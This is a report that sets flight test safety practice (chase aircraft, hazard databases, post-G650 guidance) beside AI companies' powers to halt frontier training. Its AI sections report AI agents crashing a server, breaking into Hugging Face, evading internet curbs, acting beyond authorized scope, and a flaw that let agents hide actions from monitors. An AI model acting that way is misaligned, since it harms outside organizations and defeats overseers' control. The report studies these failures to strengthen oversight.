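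The board also has to compare the danger chase adds with its benefit. If chase prevents the loss of the test aircraft with probability p per flight, and causes a collision that destroys both aircraft with probability c, it reduces the expected number of aircraft lost only if p > 2c. For example, if chase saved the test aircraft once in 5,000 flights (an invented figure), collisions would have to be rarer than once in 10,000. Real figures would require records of accidents avoided as well as collisions and flights. The comparison is much easier for the XB-70 formation, because the aircraft that joined for the photographs were not there to protect a test. They also raised the number of pairs that could collide from one, the bomber and its T-38 chase, to ten, not counting the Learjet.

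A safety board could still miss a similar flight today because it reviews test plans, and a photo session added after the last test point might not appear in one. The simplest solution would be for the officer who approves a test flight to approve everything the aircraft will do between takeoff and landing.

### Cameras, datalinks and uncrewed aircraft

Some substitutes reduce the need for chase aircraft to fly close to the test aircraft. The Edwards instruction says control rooms may need live video of the aircraft in flight. With a datalink, an area chase crew can follow the test aircraft's position without keeping it in sight, so they can wait at a distance and join only if something goes wrong. For small uncrewed aircraft, a safety operator can take control without asking the control room.

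These tools replace only part of the chase pilot's job. A camera fixed to the test aircraft shows the areas its designers chose, while a chase pilot can move to the other side or look underneath. A drone carrying the camera could also move around the aircraft, without putting a second crew in danger, but it could still hit the test aircraft.

NASA still uses crewed chase for the X-59, its quiet supersonic research aircraft. ASDNews' *NASA Chase Aircraft Ensures X-59's Safety in Flight* (2026) describes two types at Armstrong. The F/A-18 is more agile at low speed and gives photographers a better view, while the F-15 keeps up better in supersonic flight. Crewed chase is especially useful for a new aircraft like this, because engineers know least about where to put the cameras. Omitting crewed chase is easier to justify when a familiar aircraft is only testing new software or avionics, because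 there may be nothing unusual to see from outside.

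## How test organizations share what went wrong

Test teams find many hazards by learning from other people's tests, through old worksheets, accident reports and conversations with colleagues. At Edwards, the Air Force requires authors to do this for every new safety plan. Manufacturers mostly do it by choice. The public hazard database built for them went years without new entries, then went offline for about a year and a half.

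### The loop at Edwards

According to Demsher, the Air Force Test Center's rules require anyone writing a safety plan at Edwards to review lessons and hazard worksheets from similar tests and consider whether any of the same hazards apply. They can look up earlier tests through a system called LiveLink. Demsher also advises each unit's lead safety officer to keep a list of lessons relevant to the unit's work.

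When a program ends, its team must close the test package, which removes the test from the list of risks the commander has accepted and adds the team's lessons to the archive. The wing's test safety office must approve the closure in writing. The office also tells unit safety officers about recent unexpected test events, meaning surprises that affect whether testing can safely continue, such as an exceeded limit. Other teams can therefore learn about a problem long before the program that found it closes.

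The rule requires authors to search but doesn't ensure that they do it well. An author in a hurry could copy an old worksheet, including controls that seemed to work only because nothing went wrong. Reviewers could check for this by asking which earlier tests the author read about and whether the crews on those tests ever had to rely on the controls.

Security rules also limit what people can find. Even a unit's lead safety officer may not have access to some of the unit's packages. A team working on a secret aircraft can presumably read lessons from ordinary programs, but its own lessons will reach far fewer people.

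### The societies and their workshops

Outside the Air Force's system, testers share lessons mainly through professional societies. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP) and the Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE) hold annual symposia and keep archives of papers. In November 1994, members of both societies and of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics formed the Flight Test Safety Committee.

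The Flight Test Safety Committee is a small group of volunteers, many of whom work for competing companies. In 2014 its board included people from Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier, Gulfstream, Bell, Northrop Grumman, the FAA and NASA. It runs a workshop in North America every year and occasionally runs others in Europe. According to the committee's *2019 FTSW Program* (2019), an Air Force officer presented the accident report on an A-29 light attack aircraft at that year's workshop, and another session covered lessons from a NASA study of pilots' breathing.

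The organizers of the 2025 workshop told attendees not to record the talks and to protect the reputations of speakers and their employers, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *FTSW Greensboro Welcome Chairman Comments* (2025). They also barred anyone from using the material in a press release or article without the author's written consent. The committee itself posts videos of workshop talks, most of them with searchable transcripts, so the rules mainly give speakers some control over how other people use their material.

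The committee also publishes a newsletter, a podcast and recommended practices. In 2024 its newsletter reprinted a test conductor's slides on the 1995 X-31 crash. In spring 2026 the committee posted a list of standard radio calls from the Manufacturers Flight Test Council.

### Two public databases

NASA runs a lessons-learned system for its own programs and projects. In a filing about commercial space reporting, the FAA describes the system's contents as official, reviewed lessons that the public can search. The system covers all kinds of NASA work, so a flight test team has to pick out the relevant entries.

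NASA and the FAA built a more specialized tool, the Flight Test Safety Database, which went online in April 2007. It listed test maneuvers with their hazards, risk levels and precautions. The first entries covered the tests needed to certify large transport airplanes. Under a NASA contract, the National Test Pilot School in Mojave collected material from FAA offices and manufacturers.

According to NASA, reviewers screened company data for commercial secrets, and the database left out references to specific accidents. This probably made companies more willing to contribute, but it also meant readers could not tell whether a hazard had caused a fatal accident or was only an engineer's concern.

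Stuart Rogerson, chairman of the Flight Test Safety Committee, said in its *FTSW Chair Update 2026* (2026) that the database had been "stagnant for years", with no new hazard analyses. The FAA paid for it and NASA managed it, on a system so old that updating it to current cybersecurity standards was impractical. It went offline around the end of 2024.

A replacement called Safety Net went online after the May 2026 workshop. It uses a large language model to search the old worksheets and returns each relevant one unchanged, with an explanation of why it might apply. The committee chose not to let it combine worksheets or write new ones. Rogerson said subtle errors could be critical and that testers should do the critical thinking themselves. The Air Force Test Center has been less cautious and lets its own AI tool write first drafts of hazard analyses.

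Rogerson estimated from trials that Safety Net finds 90% to 95% of the relevant worksheets. When it misses one, the user sees no sign of it. If ten worksheets are relevant and the tool has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it will find all ten about 60% of the time. At 90%, it will find all ten about 35% of the time. The committee's *Guidelines for Use* warn that nobody has validated the search tool's answers and that people use it at their own risk.

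The age of the collection is a bigger problem. Rogerson says in *Safety Net THA tool is online* that the first version contains only worksheets from the old database. He doubts that any of them cover electric aircraft, so teams working on the least familiar designs will probably find little help there. The committee plans to accept new worksheets after removing the names of the organizations that wrote them.

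The main obstacle to replacing the database seems to have been that no organization considered its upkeep part of its job. Bart Henwood, NASA's project manager, had given a similar reason in 2007 for why nobody had built such a database sooner. Cost was probably a smaller obstacle, since a contractor had a trial version working about two months after receiving the old data, and Rogerson put the running cost of the language model at roughly $350 a month.

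| Channel | Who contributes | Who can read it | Who must consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards archive | Teams closing their test packages | People with accounts and the necessary clearance | Authors of new safety plans |
| SETP and SFTE symposia | Speakers from companies, government and test schools | Attendees and users of the societies' archives | Nobody |
| Committee workshops | Volunteer speakers | Attendees; the public for talks posted online | Nobody |
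| NASA lessons-learned system | NASA programs and projects | The public | Nobody outside NASA |
| Flight Test Safety Database, now Safety Net | Originally the FAA, NASA and manufacturers; no new entries yet | The public | Nobody, though the committee urges teams to search it |

### Why competitors share, and what stops them

Flight testing is a small profession, and people move between its organizations. Tom Huff oversaw Navy flight testing at Patuxent River and then joined Gulfstream in 2012, the year after its G650 business jet crashed during a test. His main job there was to help bring in a safety management system, a formal way for a whole company to manage risk, according to the introduction to Huff in *Safety Management In A Fly by wire world*. He also served on the committee's board with employees of Gulfstream's competitors. People in such a small group are likely to know someone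 to call about a strange result, and may well need the same favor later.

Companies also gain little from a competitor's crash. The crash might delay the competitor's product, but it can alarm customers and regulators about the whole industry. After the SpaceShipTwo accident, the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, quoted NTSB chairman Christopher Hart's remark that "anybody's accident is everybody's accident".

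Legal protection encourages witnesses to be frank. The Air Force normally investigates a serious accident twice. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality because it uses their statements only to prevent other accidents. A separate accident board then writes a report for the public. The A-29 report presented in 2019 was one of these public reports, so a mixed audience could hear it. The frankest testimony usually stays inside the military. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports.

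An ordinary hazard worksheet that a company shares voluntarily has no such protection. If the worksheet rated a hazard catastrophic, a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger. The details most useful to other testers, such as the exact angle at which a wing stalled, may be the ones a manufacturer most wants to keep from competitors.

Removing the company's name helps hide the source when many companies fly similar aircraft, but much less when the design is unusual. Anyone reading about a large tiltrotor that rolled over during a fast descent would immediately think of the V-22, and removing enough detail to hide the aircraft would also remove most of the lesson.

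### The guidance that followed the G650 crash

A Gulfstream G650 stalled just after liftoff at Roswell, New Mexico, in April 2011, and all four people aboard died. The NTSB concluded that Gulfstream might have prevented the errors behind the accident with better-organized test procedures, a manual describing them and training on that manual. In October 2012 the NTSB asked the Flight Test Safety Committee to work with the FAA on operating guidance for manufacturers and guidelines on safety management. It also told Gulfstream to share its lessons with other manufacturers.

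The NTSB wanted replies within 90 days, according to AOPA's *NTSB issues flight test safety recommendations*. The letter that the Flight Test Safety Committee called its "initial response," *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61*, is dated November 2014, about two years later. The committee said that it had asked manufacturers for their best practices but that the FAA had declined to co-author the request. The committee expected to finish collecting and posting the practices by September 2015.

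The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* appeared in February 2017, more than four years after the NTSB's request. It advises companies to write an operating manual, limit working hours across the test organization and schedule reviews at which engineers compare results with predictions before moving on. It also recommends an independent safety officer with authority to stop testing. The guidance calls research into earlier lessons and similar hazard analyses "non-negotiable".

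Manufacturers do not have to follow this advice. The NTSB got the document it had asked for, but publication alone does not show how many companies changed their manuals.

The work on safety management has gone more slowly. In 2014 the committee expected to finish a set of audit questions by September 2015. A version existed by 2017, but in 2025 Rogerson said the final checklist had stalled. In May 2026, more than 13 years after the NTSB's request, the checklist was on hold until the FAA finished revising its order on flight test risk.

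### The commercial space database

After SpaceShipTwo broke up, the NTSB called for a database of lessons from commercial space mishaps. The FAA's filing describes a voluntary program with an online form, and a "future" lessons-learned system to go with it. More than eight years after the NTSB adopted its accident report, GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (December 2023) found that the industry still had no formal way to share lessons. Companies and agencies shared them informally. Earlier FAA attempts at a formal system had failed, and the agency was consulting an advisory committee about another.

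GAO counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches from 2000 to early 2023, about 12%. The FAA had let the company involved lead the investigation of every mishap for which the FAA was the lead agency, so much of the detailed knowledge started with that company. GAO also found that a new vehicle's early flights fail more often. Newcomers would therefore gain a lot from a shared database, but many of the lessons in it would have to come from established companies.

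This helps explain why the G650 guidance was finished and the space database was not. A few volunteers can write a guidance document once, but a database needs companies to keep contributing and someone to maintain it. The flight test database lost that support.

### Whether shared lessons change later tests

Evidence that a shared lesson changed a later test is scarce. The clearest case between organizations is an old one, NACA's work on inertia coupling, which led to a recommended fix for the Air Force's F-100A. The workshops offer much weaker evidence. At the 2025 meeting, Terry Pierce of HondaJet said he had obtained authors' permission to use their presentations in discussions at work, but he did not describe a test that changed as a result.

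FAA test pilot Rod Huete claimed in 2007 that a widely available database could have prevented many flight test accidents. But a Gulfstream G650 crashed four years after the database went online with hazard data for that class of airplane. The most important warning came from Gulfstream's own program, in which stalls on two earlier flights had nearly ended in crashes. NTSB members criticized the company for continuing without fully analyzing those stalls.

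Other teams also missed warnings they already had. The X-31 team had its own simulator results, and Scaled had the FAA's circular on hazard analysis. A larger database would probably not have helped either team. A more useful rule would require authors to list the surprises already recorded in their own program and explain to the review board why each does or does not matter to the next test.

Wider sharing is more useful when the people at risk are not flight test professionals. In January 2026 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations after two Hawker business jets crashed during stall tests that the manufacturer requires after certain maintenance. Five people died, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations for Hawker Stall Tests*. Godlewski reports in *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations After Fatal Hawker Stall Test Accidents* that the NTSB asked the National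 Business Aviation Association to warn its members that these aircraft may stall in unacceptable ways. The NTSB said these flights require more training and experience than line pilots typically have. These pilots have little reason to attend a flight test workshop or search a database of test hazards, so the warning has to reach them through their own association and the aircraft's manuals.

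## Who can stop frontier AI training or release today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train many of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has published rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. Each company's own staff assess the risk, and its managers usually make the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026, in several cases after their models broke into other organizations' systems. These halts show that the two companies can stop their own work, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone else could make them stop.

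A model goes through several stages, and a body that can block one stage may be unable to block another. In pretraining, the developer teaches the model to predict text from a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks and rewards success. Before releasing the model to customers, the developer may let employees use it for their own work, which is called internal deployment. A model that can run code or use other tools can do damage during RL or internal deployment, so a body that can veto only the release may act too late to prevent it.

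### Who assesses, reviews and decides

The table shows the arrangements as of December 2026. The entries for "management" are partly inferred from the fact that the people who run a company can normally stop its projects.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Who writes the risk assessment | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff, as a risk report | Google DeepMind staff, as a safety case |
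| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders | Management; outside reviewers in some cases | Internal review groups |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Management; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve some reports | Launch Review forum, for releases |
| To whom reviewers report | OpenAI's leadership | Anthropic, but the Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers | Management |
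| Who can block a training run | Leadership; the power of the board's safety committee is unclear | Management; the board and Trust when they must approve the report | Management |
| Who can block internal use | Same as for training | Same as for training | Safety case reviewers, for large rollouts of highly capable models |
| Who can block a release | Leadership; the board's safety committee | Same as for training | Launch Review forum |

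OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group therefore only advises, like the safety review board at Edwards.

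OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before wider release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says the determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Read literally, this would let a model pass a stage without the group examining it.

The Safety and Security Committee has more independent power, at least on paper. It belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors of the for-profit company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured the committee's authority to require safeguards, including halting a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested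 a delay and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back.

Those delays are the best evidence that someone other than OpenAI's executives can hold back a model. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed and why. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could stop a training run. As of September, OpenAI had not published how it defines the "safety and security" decisions that the committee may review.

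The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. When considering a delay, a director on both boards has to protect the nonprofit's mission while also being responsible for the business that would lose money. Under the restructuring agreements, the company's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do.

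OpenAI's internal reviewers have also been changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) lists several safety leaders who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

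Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, without that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But companies are most tempted to hurry when several of them are close together, which is also when none has a significant lead.

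Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain why it is going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two cases in which management's agreement is not enough:

- **Marginal risk.** Anthropic may justify a decision partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.
- **Heavy redaction.** If the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report, an independent third party must review it.

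Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, to choose a majority of its board. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original announcement, which says the arrangements should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust can therefore get a review that management did not want, though an unfavorable one apparently doesn't stop training or release by itself. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which seems to be the current one, took effect in July.

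Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) says that a dedicated forum, Launch Review, approves releases at Google DeepMind. A council of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements the launch reviews, but Google does not say that the council approves releases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes another internal group, which evaluates research and projects. The chief operating officer and a vice president co-chair the group, so at least one co-chair also helps run the business.

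SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model externally. The company also does this before large internal rollouts once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Neither review comes before training. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the section thin and criticizes the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

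### OpenAI's halts in July and August

OpenAI's most serious incident of the year began with a decision not to stop a test. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) to a test of their hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed such tests on July 7. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI took about a week to realize its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

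A stronger board-level veto would probably not have helped on June 27. The people looking at the activity could have recommended a stop, but they did not think it was serious enough to recommend one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes a smaller halt. OpenAI's tests had cleared a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, and employees were given limited access to it. During that use, the model failed in ways the tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

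The Hugging Face attack led to a much broader halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Another reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cyberattacks.

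Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause did not cover smaller-scale training, other research or work on customer products. OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run longer than the others, until August 28. It also kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI's announcement does not name a person or committee that ordered the pause or would approve a restart. The company later said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

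OpenAI also extended its monitoring, because its monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the attack. It estimated that the new system used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

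Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios. She argued that a developer should pause for as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. By that measure, the August pause was too short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, and another agent got past its internet restrictions 23 days later.

### The pause of September 20 to October 1

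On September 20, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it off the live internet. La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later and that a person responded within three more minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going.

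Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* adds that this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the August deadline applied to this alert, stopping the run took five times as long as OpenAI allowed. Staff had the warning and the means to act on it, but when the automatic stop failed, they apparently weren't sure whether it was their job to take over.

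OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, while ChatGPT and some research continued. OpenAI decided to restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new run with better training against unwanted behavior.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

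The evidence for restarting training came from OpenAI. Teams of its AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), does not say who approved the restart.

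The same account describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the two organizations said they had not verified the fixes.

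The training run had a safety case, but its main assumption, that the model could not reach the live internet, was wrong. OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the stop that should have followed did not. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases, of the kind other safety-critical industries use, as an aspiration.

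OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This is an improvement if the automatic system works, but if people have to decide whether to stop, most of the delay may come before anyone gives the order, as it did in September.

### A shelved release and Anthropic's pauses

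OpenAI also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a September 2026 Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorized. On November 18, OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards. It isn't clear whether the company's leadership or the board's committee made the decision. If the committee blocked the launch over the executives' objections, this would be the strongest known use of its power.

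Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the company accidentally left the models without proper isolation. In the same year, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Lower-risk training was apparently exempt. Anthropic decided on these halts itself, and there is no sign that an outside body had to approve the restart.

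Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. If so, this was the only one of these halts that did not follow a failure or a bad test result.

InfoCom also reports that OpenAI complained that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. This is a strong reason to doubt that voluntary halts will last when competition is close. By December both companies were proposing common rules, but OpenAI's proposal left open who would enforce them.

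### What outsiders can enforce

Outside evaluators are gaining access to AI companies, but not the power to stop training or release. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Such access can be useful. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI then had to fix. But OpenAI had already decided on its own that it was safe to resume training. An evaluator who objects can warn the company and perhaps the public, but must rely on one of them to act.

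The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but a signatory that ignored its auditor would break a public promise without breaking the law. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described the accord as a way for companies to "self-police".

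California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties for violations. OpenAI's framework for this purpose is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company could face penalties for breaking it. However, Not For Private Gain points out that this framework mostly covers models used outside the company. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level.

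OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI therefore appears able to break the commitment most relevant to a dangerous training run without a penalty under SB 53. The commitment was also incomplete when OpenAI first needed it, because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September without first updating the framework to set out the safeguards for that level.

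OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, states the company's support for mandatory national requirements. Monitoring would help someone notice a problem, but a law would still have to assign someone the duty to stop the run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can use it to stop a model in December 2026. As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state. These bills could make reviewers more trustworthy, but neither would let an auditor halt a training run.

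The European Commission has the clearest outside power over a model's availability. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

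The Commission has much less power over training and internal use, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it probably could not have ordered OpenAI to end the training run of September 20, and certainly not within 30 minutes.

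## What an AI counterpart to flight test review would need

Most of the organization of flight test review doesn't depend on aircraft physics, so an AI company could copy it. OpenAI has proposed rough equivalents of several parts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried a few of them. Two important parts are still mostly missing: a reviewer with no stake in the run who sets its risk level, and an outsider who can delay a restart.

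### What the reviewers would review

A hazard sheet needs to cover a specific activity. "The model" is too broad a subject, because the same model creates different hazards in a sealed training environment and in an employee's email account. A developer would need a set of sheets for each training run, and another set each time it gave the model to new users or connected it to new tools.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists much of what the accompanying plan could contain, including the dates of the training run, the expected computing power, a description of the training data, the expected capabilities and how the company will monitor risk. The proposal is about disclosure to the public or trusted partners, but an internal board would need the same facts.

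Technical reviewers would then ask whether the run or evaluation will answer its question, and whether it needs its most dangerous conditions to do so. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation for which the company had deliberately disabled safety systems. Disabling them can be reasonable, because evaluators can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. A technical reviewer could have confirmed that this reason applied, and a safety board could then have asked for much stronger isolation.

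OpenAI's preferred document is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed for both development and deployment decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's argument to a particular context. A case for one environment would therefore not cover a model that escapes it.

A safety case argues for a conclusion, so its writer has a reason to stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. A hazard sheet lists ways a test could cause harm. The safety case for the run that OpenAI had to stop on September 20 contained a false assumption. Hazard sheets would not necessarily have exposed it, but reviewers who had to list causes would at least have had to ask how an agent might reach the internet.

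### Who sets the risk level and who approves

Under OpenAI's September proposal, several senior managers would review the safety documents for a reinforcement learning run, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. As proposed, this is stronger than the arrangement at Edwards, where a commander can overrule the whole board.

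However, some of these reviewers may also be responsible for the run. OpenAI wants the performance reviews of the managers in charge to cover the safety case and any incident response. That gives the managers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to describe an incident as minor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the vetoes to the company's board and its technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all.

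A review still needs an independent risk rating, even if it adds vetoes. The reviewers could each write down a risk level before they meet, and the level they agree on could determine who has to approve the run. The ladder below is only a suggestion.

| Risk level | Example | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A model no more capable than earlier ones, with no outside tools | Head of the research group |
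| Medium | A more capable model using tools in a sealed environment | Executive in charge of research |
| High | A more capable model with outside tools, or one near a danger threshold | Chief executive, with the consent of the board's safety committee |

In the Air Force, sending a decision to someone more senior normally gives it to a person under less pressure from the test schedule. This works less well in a company, because the chief executive answers to investors for the launch date and may be under more pressure than the research leader. Top-level approval therefore needs the consent of someone who does not run the business. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could give that consent, but neither now has a clearly stated duty to decide whether each high-risk run can go ahead.

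The board would also need its own source of information. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that frontier developers set up an internal audit function that reports to the directors instead of to senior management. Auditors could tell a board committee whether staff were following the stop rules, which part-time directors cannot easily find out. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. The auditors would still be employees, so they would make the board better informed but would not make the company's judgment independent.

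### Recorded dissent

OpenAI's guidelines also cover dissents. thezvi's outline of the guidelines pairs these with "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a run has failed and explain why. A dissent is close to the coordination comment at Edwards. A useful version would send the approver the unedited objection with the team's written answer.

OpenAI and three former employees soon gave conflicting accounts of whether its staff could safely disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe how OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment teams. Wang had co-led the safety case program. They write that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*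 reports that OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. An OpenAI executive denied that the company fires people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, reviewers should not have to guess what they may tell an outside assessor. The rules should name the people who may receive technical evidence and let employees send it to them without a manager's approval.

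### A hazard sheet for an agent with outside tools

The sheet below is for an invented eight-week reinforcement learning run. The agents do research tasks by running code and using three approved services outside the company. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, so the board would probably first recommend replacing the services with stored copies. The sheet assumes the technical reviewers agreed that stored copies would not work.

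| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent uses a tool to act beyond the scope its task authorizes |
| Causes | (a) The scoring rewards agents that break rules to finish a task. (b) An approved service provides a route to an unapproved one. (c) An agent finds a working password or access key. (d) Monitoring fails or does not cover part of the run. (e) Staff see a warning but do not know whose job it is to act. |
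| Effect | Break-in at another organization; exposure of private data; a copy of the model outside the company's control |
| Controls | (a) Before the run, independent reviewers shall check a sample of tasks and their scoring. (b) The head of security shall approve each service, and its owner shall consent in writing. (c) Security staff shall block the use of any credential that the company did not issue for the run. (d) The run conductor shall not start or continue the run without working monitors. (e) A named run conductor shall be on duty at all times and shall practice a manual stop every week. |
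| Stop criteria | Any attempt to reach an unapproved system or evade monitoring; loss of monitoring for one minute; a serious alert that nobody has shown to be false within five minutes |
| Stop authority | Automatic stop first. If it fails, the run conductor shall stop the run by hand at once. Anyone on the monitoring team may order a stop. |
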